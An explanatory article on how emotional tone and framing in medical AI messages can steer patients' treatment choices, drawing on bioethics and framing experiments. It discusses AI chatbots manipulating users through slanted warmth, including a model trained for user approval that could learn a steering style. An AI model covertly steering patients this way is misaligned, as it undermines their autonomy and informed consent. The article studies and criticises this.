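# Emotional Tone and Persuasion in Medical AI

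## What tone, framing and neutrality mean in medical decisions

The emotional tone of a medical message is its manner (warm, alarmed, cheerful, flat), as distinct from the facts it states. Tone now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because software explains diagnoses, lays out treatment options and drafts consent information. Most of this software runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that train on text and generate written or spoken replies. A kind tone can help a frightened person take in bad news, but it can also push them towards one treatment when another would have suited them just as well. Doctors, sociologists and ethicists were arguing about this long before software could write to patients.

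### One decision, two messages

*Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes a hypothetical 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer that has not reached her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide. A surgeon can remove the whole breast (mastectomy) or only the tumour and a margin of tissue (lumpectomy), with radiation afterwards. The paper puts ten-year survival at about 80% with either treatment, which was the figure at the time. Since survival is about the same, the choice depends on how much she minds losing the breast, going through weeks of radiation, or worrying about the tissue that remains. This makes it a preference-sensitive decision, which is a choice between medically reasonable options that depends on what the patient values.

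Suppose she reads one of these two messages.

> Survival is the same with both treatments. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

> Survival is the same with both treatments. Happily, lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation follow. Sadly, mastectomy removes the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

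The second message adds two adverbs and no medical facts. Swapping the adverbs would reverse the direction of the push. Whether they would sway a real patient is an empirical question. The quantity to measure is the steering effect, which is the difference in the share of people choosing an option when the tone changes but the facts $F$ stay the same.

$$\text{steering effect} = P(\text{lumpectomy} \mid \text{tone}_2, F) - P(\text{lumpectomy} \mid \text{tone}_1, F)$$

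As an invented example, if 60 women in 100 chose lumpectomy after the first message and 70 in 100 chose it after the second, the steering effect would be 10 percentage points.

Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or with different emphasis, such as "80% are alive after ten years" or "20% have died". It overlaps with tone, because the mortality version also sounds grimmer, but a writer can change either one without changing the other. Either change counts as a nudge if it shifts choices predictably without removing any option.

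A message has affective neutrality when its emotional tone does not favour one acceptable option over another. A neutral message can still be warm, as in "This is a hard choice, and many women feel torn about it." A flat description of mastectomy placed after a glowing one of lumpectomy strongly favours lumpectomy. An urgent tone is appropriate when only one option is acceptable, as when someone with crushing chest pain is wondering whether to wait until Monday.

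Perceived empathy is how caring a message seems to readers or patients. It does not measure the message's accuracy or its effect on choices. Emotional transparency means disclosing that a system detects or responds to emotion, how it does so, and why. A chatbot that softens its wording when a user sounds worried, and tells the user so, is transparent, but it may still steer the user's choices.

### Neutral tone, neutral content and giving advice

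A calm message can still be badly slanted. A leaflet could describe both operations in the same calm tone but leave out that survival is equal, and most readers would have no way to notice. The pair of messages above has the opposite fault, since the content is balanced but the tone is slanted.

A recommendation differs from both tone and framing. A doctor who says "You told me that keeping your job going matters most, and radiation means daily visits for weeks, so I would lean towards mastectomy" openly favours one option and gives a reason that the patient can check against her own life, without relying on dread or relief. A doctor can also decline to recommend anything and still make one option sound unbearable. So a rule against emotional steering need not forbid advice, though people who write about neutrality often treat the two as the same.

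Informed consent requires that a patient understand and agree to a treatment before it begins. Before the 1970s, American law judged disclosure from the physician's point of view. Canterbury v. Spence (1972) shifted the emphasis to what the patient needs in order to choose, namely some familiarity with the alternatives and their hazards. This standard is mainly about content, so a doctor could disclose every option and risk but still use a tone that makes one option seem unthinkable.

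In the usual account of shared decision-making, the clinician brings medical knowledge, the patient brings aims and values, and they reach a decision together. Tone does not fit neatly into this division of roles. The word "sadly", for example, expresses a value judgement by the clinician or the software rather than the patient, but it looks like part of the medical information.

### From affective neutrality to empathy

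The phrase "affective neutrality" originally had a different meaning. In *The Social System* (1951), the American sociologist Talcott Parsons used it for one of the norms of the physician's role, that a doctor should treat a medical problem on objective grounds, whether or not the doctor likes the patient. Parsons had done fieldwork among doctors, mainly around Boston, and thought the norm solved practical problems. Patients have to let a near-stranger examine their bodies and hear things they might not tell a spouse, and they will do so more readily if the role rules out intimacy. The norm also protects the doctor's judgement. One eminent surgeon, who had seen patients, including a nine-year-old boy, through long recoveries from dangerous operations, told Parsons that he would not have trusted himself to decide on a second operation in such a case, because he would lean towards sparing the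 patient pain even when operating was probably best.

Parsons also argued that sick people are unusually open to exploitation and find rational judgement unusually hard, because they are helpless, lack technical knowledge and are often upset. Critics later took this to mean that patients are passive. In *The Sick Role and the Role of the Physician Reconsidered* (1975), Parsons rejected that reading but insisted that the relationship is still unequal, because the doctor has the expertise and a special duty of care. If that is right, a tone that would be harmless between equals may influence a patient more when it comes from a doctor, or from an AI system that sounds like one.

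Parsons's norm of affective neutrality applies to the doctor's attitude, while in the breast cancer example the term describes the message. A doctor can frighten a patient into surgery while feeling nothing, or explain two options fairly while close to tears. The message-based sense can also be applied to software without settling whether software feels anything.

In 1963 the sociologist Renée Fox and the psychiatrist Harold Lief gave the professional ideal its best-known name, "detached concern". After observing medical students, they suggested that the detachment students learn in order to dissect a cadaver also seems to let them listen to patients without becoming emotionally involved. Doctors writing in the leading journals of that period mostly stressed the dangers of emotional engagement. But by the late 1960s, many patients were protesting against doctors who seemed not to care.

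The physician and ethicist Jodi Halpern made the fullest case against detachment in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001), arguing that treatment goes better when it is based on empathy rather than detached objectivity. In Halpern's account, empathy helps doctors learn more, because patients tend to hint at emotional matters before stating them and often say no more if the doctor asks a competent question but shows no feeling. Empathy also builds trust, and patients who sense that a doctor is worried about them are more likely to follow treatment. Halpern recommends "engaged curiosity", a continuing interest in how the particular patient sees things, supported by emotional responsiveness.

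One of Halpern's own cases shows that a warm tone does not help every patient. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, had suddenly paralysed a powerful businessman in his fifties from the neck down. Halpern approached him gently and sorrowfully, which shamed him, and he lost interest in talking. On a later visit Halpern took a firm, businesslike tone and asked what he had disliked. He shouted, and then began to trust Halpern. The same gentle manner might have suited another patient, so nobody can judge the effect of a tone from the words alone.

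Halpern makes a strong case against coldness, but writes mostly about disclosure, trust and adherence, and less about choices between two acceptable treatments. The case even gives some reason to be cautious about warmth in those choices. If feeling cared for makes patients more likely to take a prescribed drug, then warmth already changes what they do, usually for the better when the drug is the right one.

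Medicine has largely moved toward Halpern's view. *Your pain is not mine* (2021), a critique of clinical empathy, describes empathy as having slowly replaced detached concern as the core value of medical care. It distinguishes affective empathy (responding emotionally to what another person feels) from cognitive empathy (understanding another person's state of mind from their perspective). Detached concern survives in training, though. In a Swedish study of medical students, *Between scientific capital and emotional capital* (2026), a third-year student called switching off empathy a coping strategy that one learns as a doctor.

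### Four models of the doctor, and what each asks of tone

How far a doctor may try to influence a patient is a separate question from how much the doctor should feel. Emanuel and Emanuel sorted the answers about influence into four models, which the Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* still uses. For each model, they wrote a speech from a doctor to the woman with breast cancer. The speeches give a fair idea of the tone that would suit each model, though tone was not their subject.

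The paternalistic doctor is a guardian who decides what is best for the patient and selects information that will encourage consent. This doctor tells the woman that lumpectomy with radiation is "to be preferred", has already asked the radiation therapist to come and see her, and describes chemotherapy as a few months of hardship for possible extra years without cancer. In this model, the doctor may use a reassuring or urgent tone to secure agreement. Emanuel and Emanuel accept the model in emergencies, when waiting for consent could do irreversible harm, but see little case for it as an ideal for routine care.

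At the other end, the informative doctor is a technical expert who supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice. The doctor's speech is mostly figures, including a 30% to 40% chance that the tumour returns in the breast after a lumpectomy without radiation. This model comes closest to requiring affective neutrality, but it also rules out recommendations, in case the doctor's will displaces the patient's. Emanuel and Emanuel object that people rightly find a skilled but detached doctor deficient. They also think the model wrongly assumes that patients' values are fixed and known, when people are often unsure what they want and able to revise it. These objections are to detachment and the ban on advice, not to an even tone as such.

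The interpretive doctor acts as a counsellor, helping the patient work out what she already values and which treatment fits, and needs enough warmth to get her talking. When summing up, doctors may pass off their own values as the patient's, and an overwhelmed patient may accept them. The doctor in the sample speech arguably does a little of this. In a passage that is supposed to reflect the woman's own position back to her, the doctor says that radiation fights her cancer "without disfigurement", which is a loaded way of describing the alternative.

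Emanuel and Emanuel favour the deliberative model, in which the doctor resembles a friend or teacher and argues for what the patient should do. In their example, the doctor urges a woman with breast cancer to enter a chemotherapy trial, partly because earlier volunteers made it possible for women like her to avoid a mastectomy. This appeal is emotional but open, because the doctor labels it a recommendation, gives the reasons and mentions having no part in the study. The model permits persuasion but rules out coercion, which is influence that removes or penalises options, for example by threat. A coercive tone implies such pressure without stating it. The model therefore depends heavily on the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's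 reasoning. People disagree about where the line between them runs. Critics add that doctors have no special knowledge of how to rank health against the other things people value.

In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play all four doctors, as a first step towards letting patients choose a style. They gave it the same breast cancer case with a description of each approach. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor recommended mastectomy as "the most definitive way" to remove all the cancer and warned that delay could let it progress, whereas the paternalistic doctor of 1992 had recommended lumpectomy. GPT-4's deliberative doctor settled on lumpectomy, and none of the printed extracts mentions that survival is equal after either operation. Asking for a different manner therefore also changed which treatment was recommended, so comparing the dialogues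 cannot show how much of the persuasion came from tone.

### Where AI now takes part

The tone of medical AI reaches patients differently depending on how the AI is used. With a chatbot, the patient reads the model's words directly, often with no clinician involved. In patient portals, the websites where people message their clinics, software drafts replies that a clinician can edit and send, so the model's tone goes out under the clinician's name. Consent aids explain a procedure and its risks before the patient signs. Decision support tools suggest a diagnosis or treatment to the clinician, so any alarm or confidence in their wording affects the patient indirectly.

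Chatbot use is by far the best documented. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, and since July users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records to it. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported more than 40 million daily users with healthcare questions. A May survey by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases among first-time users and people aged 45 and over, an age at which serious treatment decisions become more common. Some of this use comes close to a clinical decision. Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*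 (2026) reports that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results, and that nearly all of these users find the information helpful. None of the surveys measures how many people choose a treatment because of what they read. KFF found that 56% of adults thought they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, but its question does not cover the second message to the woman with breast cancer, in which every medical fact is true.

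## Arguments over when emotional language becomes manipulation

Bioethicists have tended to call any influence that falls between argument and threat manipulation. The words "happily" and "sadly" in the second message to the woman with breast cancer fall in that range. The category is so varied that people can agree manipulation is wrong and still disagree about a particular sentence.

### From rational persuasion to coercion

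Bioethicists mostly use a classification from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. In their scheme, manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion, which they limit to threats that a person cannot resist. On the standard view, rational persuasion is always permissible and coercion almost never is. The bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby objects in *Between Reason and Coercion* (2012) that the middle category is far too wide. A professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating them, as would a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day.

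Blumenthal-Barby drops the label "manipulation" and divides the middle ground between rational persuasion and coercion by how the influence works. Reason-bypassing influence, such as framing, defaults and subconscious cues, goes around a person's reasoning, often without their noticing. Reason-countering influence plays on feelings, desires or social pressure, and the person is often well aware of it. Appeals to what other people do can work either way. Someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without thinking about why, while an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers clearly feels the pressure.

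Some invented sentences show where tone can fall along this range. "Radiation means daily visits for weeks, and you said you can't miss work" gives the woman a reason she can check. "Happily, lumpectomy keeps most of the breast" probably bypasses her reasoning, because few readers stop to examine an adverb. "Imagine looking in the mirror every morning" is more likely to counter her reasoning, since she will notice the dread but may not be able to shake it off. "If you refuse this operation, I won't go on treating you" is a threat, and if she has no other doctor it amounts to coercion. Nudges fall at different points in the range, since a default option may bypass reasoning while a clearer chart of the risks helps her think.

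Philosophers who keep the word "manipulation" disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) groups most of the answers under bypassed reason, trickery and pressure. In an influential version of the bypassing view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the two adverbs well but fits guilt trips badly, because the target usually knows what is going on.

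In Robert Noggle's trickery account, from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Pressure accounts cover cases without trickery, such as Faden, Beauchamp and King's example of a patient who isn't convinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor has made clear that refusing would be upsetting.

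Noggle's account seems the most useful of these for judging tone, because it separates fitting emotional appeals from unfitting ones. Fear is fitting for a person with crushing chest pain, and a message that frightens them helps them see their situation correctly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, likewise hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information. They add that rational persuasion and manipulation often occur together, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Medical messages can also mix the two, which is a reason to judge each statement separately.

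Many accounts of manipulation require an intention, which a language model may not have. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effects on a person's decision-making. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as influence used without regard for whether the method reveals any reasons to the person. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval might pick up a warm style that steers them, even though nobody chose that style. On Klenk's view this could still be manipulation, because nobody took care over how the chatbot influenced users.

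### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI conversations, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm occurs whenever an influence subverts someone's reasoning, whatever they go on to do. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence changes a belief or an action in a way that goes against the person's interests.

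Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. A doctor who exaggerates a danger to get a patient to take a useful screening test does process harm, even if the test finds an early cancer and saves the patient's life. El-Sayed and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal. The meal harms the child, who is allergic to an ingredient, but the person had no way of knowing about the allergy.

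In preference-sensitive decisions, outcome harm is hard to detect. Suppose the woman would have chosen mastectomy to avoid weeks of radiation, but a warmly slanted message persuades her to have a lumpectomy instead. Her chance of survival is the same, and nothing in her medical record would look like a mistake. The harm is the weeks of treatment she would have preferred to avoid, and she may never learn that the wording influenced her choice. Counting only worse medical results therefore misses much of the harm that tone can do, and a legal rule that applies only where significant harm is likely would also fail to cover much of it.

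Scholars disagree about how much process harm matters by itself. A common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The philosopher Sarah Buss is less troubled, pointing out that people influence one another by nonrational means all the time, notably in romance, and often welcome it. Blumenthal-Barby replies that whether people welcome such influence depends on who exerts it. A woman may not mind if her husband's charisma gets her to take out the garbage, but may well mind if her physician's charisma gets her to take a medication.

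Unlike most advertisers and spouses, doctors also have a duty to promote the patient's autonomy as well as respect it. In one of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, a doctor wants a high-risk patient to take tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. The doctor compares the patient's risk with that of most women, because people respond more strongly to relative risks than to absolute ones. Even if the patient wouldn't object, the doctor has not helped her weigh the drug against her own values.

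In another example, two doctors show a patient the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. One thinks the video will help the patient appreciate the consequences, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who can only be scared into agreeing. The patient senses the attitude in each case, and the second doctor's contempt damages the relationship. A chatbot may have neither attitude, so the patient has to judge it by its manner and what is known about its makers. It is also unclear whether people expect the same of a chatbot as of a doctor, though a chatbot that talks like a doctor gives them some reason to.

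### Does every wording push somewhere?

A surgeon has to give the odds as survival or as mortality, or give both and put one first. Some defenders of nudges infer that deliberately choosing the helpful frame isn't manipulative, since the patient would get some frame anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones had to bump into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

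The subway example involves deliberate steering, so it doesn't show whether a well-meaning writer can avoid steering. Avoiding it in tone is more feasible than the objection suggests, because although every sentence has some tone, that tone doesn't necessarily favour an option.

Researchers can also test for evenness without a tone-free baseline message. They can swap the emotional wording attached to the two operations and measure the steering effect between the original and swapped versions. If the tone is the same for both operations, the swap doesn't change the message and the effect is zero. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that the tone is even, because a heavy-handed message might attract some readers and repel just as many others, so the average effect would also be zero.

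A writer cannot remove all the unevenness. A fair message has to include the phrase "removes the whole breast", which will distress many readers in any tone. One operation also has to come first, but a system can at least alternate the order between patients to avoid favouring the same one every time.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, accept that influence is unavoidable and conclude that hospitals should examine it. A hospital could audit how a language model presents survival and mortality statistics, its usual follow-up questions, and how its language varies between treatments. They argue that doctors are much harder to audit this way because their wording is less consistent. They may be too optimistic about how far anyone can trace why a model produces particular wording, but this kind of audit needs only the transcripts.

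### Does a neutral manner abandon frightened patients?

People who write to a chatbot in distress may want company as much as information, and a purely factual reply can seem like a refusal. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) explored this by giving the same three messages to two assistants they had set up on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They told one to be warm, acknowledge feelings before giving practical help, and be honest about its limits as an AI system. They told the other to give facts and next steps, with no emotional language or suggestion of companionship.

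Branch and Covaci compare a warm and a factual reply to a message from a user who hasn't slept for days and keeps thinking that everyone would be better off without them. The user doesn't want to call anyone and wants the chatbot to stay with them. Both replies point to emergency services and crisis support, and offer to help write to someone the user trusts. The warm reply also offers to stay "in this conversation". Branch and Covaci think that the warmth may keep the user engaged, but that it implies a promise of company that the system can't keep beyond the session. The factual reply makes no such promise, but may feel dismissive to someone who has just asked for company. They don't think either reply is clearly better, and suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent steps towards human help.

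They lean towards the plain manner in the other two cases. In one, a user who may have dementia tells the chatbot that it sounds like their daughter and asks if it can come and sit with them. Both assistants explain that they can't, but a person with cognitive impairment may take in the warmth but not the correction. In the other, a user asks why their application was rejected. When an institution's chatbot writes "I'm sorry you're dealing with that", it seems to side with the user against the institution's own decision.

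Branch and Covaci argue that an empathic style implies a role. In the three cases, the role is a companion, a person and an advocate. The risk arises when the system can't do what the role implies. This could also happen with a hospital's consent software. If it writes "we'll get through this together", a patient may assume that it will still be there after the operation and has no stake in which operation she picks, and both assumptions may be wrong.

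Branch and Covaci's argument is interpretive, and they acknowledge its limits. They wrote the scenarios themselves, lightly edited the replies, used a single model family and did not collect users' reactions. None of the scenarios involves a choice between treatments, so the argument applies more directly to trust than to steering patients' decisions.

They also use "affect-neutral" to mean free of emotional language, which is stricter than affective neutrality as used here. The abandonment objection is therefore a good argument against flatness but a weak one against neutrality, because a message can comfort a woman about having cancer without making either operation sound more comforting than the other.

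If caring software makes patients more likely to follow treatment, as Halpern thinks caring doctors do, even-handed warmth could still make them more inclined to accept whatever the system recommends. This matters less when the system lists options without recommending one.

### Persuasion when one option is clearly better

Neutrality between options makes sense only when more than one is acceptable. Some medical ethicists argue that a doctor who only supplies facts fails patients, because medicine involves value judgements and patients sometimes base their choices on mistakes. They think the doctor should form an opinion about what is best for the patient and argue for it rationally, while leaving the decision to the patient. This is close to Emanuel and Emanuel's deliberative model. Similarly, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence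 others, and contrasts it with the vice of doing too little, such as failing to offer helpful advice or letting a drunk person drive home.

These are defences of argument and advice, and emotional steering needs a stronger defence. Blumenthal-Barby describes a competent patient who hesitates to take a psychiatric drug. His physician knows that without it the patient will later lose the ability to make important medical decisions, so the physician describes the benefits both before and after the risks. The patient probably wouldn't approve if he knew. Blumenthal-Barby still thinks this could be justified, because it overrides the patient's autonomy now to protect it later.

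The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A man who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may not have done wrong on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. The same objection applies to sandwiching the risks. The physician could have told the patient that he stood to lose the ability to decide for himself, which is the best reason to take the drug and is alarming enough when stated plainly.

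Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) make a more permissive proposal in *Augmenting research consent*, which discusses language models that would inform people about a medical study and obtain their consent to join it. They suggest that it may be acceptable to use "beneficent persuasion", which guides people towards choices that fit their own values and long-term goals. Their rule of thumb is that a model should be no more and no less persuasive than a human researcher, and they note that human researchers may already use vivid imagery and emotionally charged language.

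The problem with this rule is that it carries over any steering humans already do, and nobody has a good measure of how much they do. Enrolment rates aren't a good measure because they also depend on factors such as staffing and access to information. A widely used model might also push everyone in the same direction, whereas the habits of many researchers could partly cancel out.

Every defence of persuasion also depends on the persuader being right about which option is better, and a confident tone is not evidence of that. When GPT-4 played the paternalistic doctor, it urged mastectomy even though the options offered equal survival. An urgent tone is easiest to defend when nearly anyone with the same medical facts would want the same treatment. In other cases, the better option depends on the patient's values, which the system has to learn first.

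### Language models as support for autonomy

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson start from the idea that nobody makes important decisions alone. A person buying a house looks at property websites, talks to relatives and gets legal advice, while the formal consent process for an operation often centres on one conversation with a doctor. Levy and Wilkinson had earlier proposed a "scaffolded" model of autonomy, in which outside supports are part of what makes a decision a person's own. All three argue that a well-designed language model could be one of these supports.

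In the proposed process, the patient first discusses goals and values with a physician. The patient then goes through the options with a consent application, at home and at their own pace. The application writes a report on the patient's questions, concerns and apparent gaps in understanding, which the physician uses to guide a second conversation before confirming consent. Patients who hold back "trivial" questions for fear of wasting a doctor's time could ask the software instead. It could also help patients clarify vague values, such as what "staying independent" would mean during treatment.

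Tone could also do the most damage when a model is helping patients make their values precise. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson acknowledge that the framing and order of a model's questions could suggest how much longevity a patient should trade for quality of life, before the patient has worked that out. Differences in warmth might have the same effect. A chatbot that replies "that's so important" to one concern and "noted" to another implies that the first matters more, without giving a reason. Patients may also treat the software as more objective than their own judgement, and a text-only model can't see distress in someone's face.

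They don't think comparing patients' choices with and without the software is enough to reveal steering, because good support should also change some choices. They suggest checking whether choices match the values patients stated earlier and stay the same when patients reconsider. They would also check whether patients remember the key facts, feel that the decision is theirs and can explain it in terms of their own priorities. Of these, the feeling of ownership is probably the easiest to produce by steering patients with a warm tone.

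One of the proposed signs of good support is especially doubtful. Well-supported patients are expected to choose complex treatments more often, because these take detailed understanding. But software that steered patients towards lucrative procedures, a danger also raised in the proposal, could produce the same pattern. Experiments that change only the tone avoid part of this problem, because a shift in choices can't come from extra information. A calmer patient might still take in the same information better.

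### Five questions for an emotional statement

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any emotional statement in a medical message.

1. Is it accurate? The feeling that it invites should suit the facts, as Noggle's standard for emotions requires. Alarm about a negligible risk does not.
2. Is it relevant to the choice? Sadness about losing a breast is relevant, but fear of disappointing the doctor is not.
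3. Does it treat all the options evenly? This means applying the same standard to each of them. Someone with crushing chest pain should hear that waiting until Monday is dangerous, and nobody needs to make going to hospital sound equally frightening.
4. Is it open about its aim? The patient should be able to tell whether a sentence is meant to comfort, warn or recommend.
5. Would the patient accept it on reflection, knowing how it works?

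The last question comes from Blumenthal-Barby, who also shows why it is hard to use. Suppose a surgeon gives survival rates instead of mortality rates. A patient may object if she hears that the surgeon did this to make her more likely to consent, but approve if she hears that the surgeon wanted to avoid frightening her and thought the operation fitted her values. Both descriptions could be true, so a fair version of the question has to mention both the likely effect on her choice and the kind motive.

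Here are four invented versions of one message to the woman with breast cancer, all with the same medical facts.

Flat:

> Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

Warm and even-handed:

> This is a hard choice, and it's normal to feel torn. Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy keeps most of the breast, and several weeks of radiation follow. Mastectomy removes the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer. Either one is a sound decision, so you can choose the one that suits your life.

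Warm and steering:

> I know how frightening this is, and I'm so glad there's a gentler way through it. Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy lets you keep most of your breast and still feel like yourself, and several weeks of radiation follow. Mastectomy means losing your whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

Alarming:

> Please don't take chances with this. Survival is the same with both operations. Lumpectomy leaves most of the breast behind, and then you face week after week of radiation. Mastectomy gets rid of the whole breast, and recovery from surgery takes longer.

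The five questions don't apply to the flat version because it has no emotional statements. They might give the following results for the other versions.

| Version | Accurate | Relevant | Even | Open about its aim | Acceptable on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and even-handed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Warm and steering | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Alarming | No | Partly | No | No | Probably not |

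The warm version that steers the patient toward lumpectomy raises a relevant concern, since many women do care about still feeling like themselves. Calling lumpectomy "gentler" is doubtful, because it has a shorter recovery but also brings weeks of radiation. The main faults are that the message offers comfort only about lumpectomy and presents a recommendation as sympathy. "I know how frightening this is" has a further problem when software writes it, because it implies that the writer is a person who has been afraid.

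The alarming version is inaccurate because "Don't take chances" suggests that one operation is safer, when survival is the same after both. Worry about the remaining breast tissue is a good reason to choose mastectomy, and a fairer message could mention it calmly.

Some failures are more serious than others. An open recommendation based on the patient's own priorities is acceptable, even though it favours one option as much as covert steering does. Inaccuracy is harder to excuse, because disclosing the purpose of a false alarm doesn't make it true.

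The even-handed version won't suit everyone either. Halpern's paralysed businessman might have hated being told that it's normal to feel torn. A frightened patient could find the flat version cold, even though it doesn't steer anyone. Careful readers could also disagree about several of the answers in the table, but researchers could check at least the last column directly. They could show patients all four versions after they have decided, explain which one they received and how it was likely to affect them, and ask whether they mind.

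## How frames, labels and fear appeals change treatment choices in experiments

Psychologists began measuring how wording shifts treatment choices in the early 1980s. In a typical experiment, volunteers imagine a diagnosis, each group reads a different version of the same information, and the researchers compare their choices. Researchers have varied the wording of a statistic, the name of a disease or a single adjective. Few of them set out to study tone, so some of the results bear on it more directly than others.

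### Survival and mortality

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage.

| Alive, out of 100 | Surgery | Radiation |
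|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 100 |
| At one year | 68 | 77 |
| At five years | 34 | 22 |

Surgery gives better odds of living five years than radiation, but 10 people in 100 die during the operation or soon after it. The decision therefore depends on how people weigh the next few months against the next few years. Other volunteers saw the same figures presented as deaths, starting with 10 for surgery and none for radiation.

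In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of people who read survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read mortality figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this framing than patients.

This result suggests that a writer could use the same tone for both options and still steer the choice. The mortality version uses the word "die" for both treatments, but only surgery kills people at the start, so the grim wording counts mostly against surgery.

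McNeil and colleagues also found that people chose surgery more often when the two treatments were named than when they were not. The names presumably brought to mind beliefs or feelings people already had about surgery and radiation.

### Reference points and feelings

The theory behind these results comes from work on gambles. Its most famous illustration is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that 72% of respondents preferred the certain programme. When the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths,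 78% preferred the gamble.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording can supply. "Saved" invites a comparison with everyone dying, and "die" invites a comparison with nobody dying. Each further life also counts for a little less than the one before. One later version of the theory gives gains and losses these values:

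$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \text{ for losses}$$

If we ignore the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 units, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93. In the other version, 400 certain deaths come to about −438 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to about −418, so the gamble looks better. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It multiplies both losses equally, so the reversal comes from the curve instead.

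Prospect theory fits the lung cancer results fairly well. People seem to care more about cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than about raising survival from 90% to 100%. But the theory explains little about "happily" and "sadly", which don't change any reference point.

A second explanation is that people may treat their immediate feeling about a phrase as information about how good or risky the option is. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes some indirect evidence for this. When people rated each programme separately, the frame changed their opinion of the certain option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. The description of a certain option normally mentions only the good or only the bad half of the outcome, so the option can seem purely good or purely bad. If the message adds the missing half ("200 people saved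 and 400 not saved"), the framing effect disappears. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* also cites work in which the pleasantness of the words alone predicted which option people chose.

Brain imaging hasn't settled whether emotion explains framing effects. Early scans linked choices that followed the frame to the amygdala, a region associated with fear, but later work found no direct role for it.

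A third explanation is that listeners treat a speaker's choice of description as a hint, since speakers usually have a reason for choosing one description over another. A doctor who says that 90 in 100 people survive an operation may well favour it, so the wording can tell a patient something about the doctor's opinion. On this account, framing effects aren't a sign of irrationality, and Kühberger largely agrees. But the hint is only as reliable as the opinion behind it, and a chatbot's phrasing may reflect only a habit of style.

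### An adjective beside the same number

*Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk* (Olchowska-Kotala, 2019) comes closer to testing tone, because its experiments keep the statistic the same and change only a short comment on it. In one experiment, 224 adults aged 40 to 90 read part of a conversation in which a doctor described the risk of bowel perforation during colonoscopy. The doctor called the risk "low", "not high", "high" or "not low", then said that it affects about 1 patient in 1,000. Participants rated whether the patient would go ahead, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average rating was 3.41 after the two reassuring comments and 2.45 after the two worrying ones.

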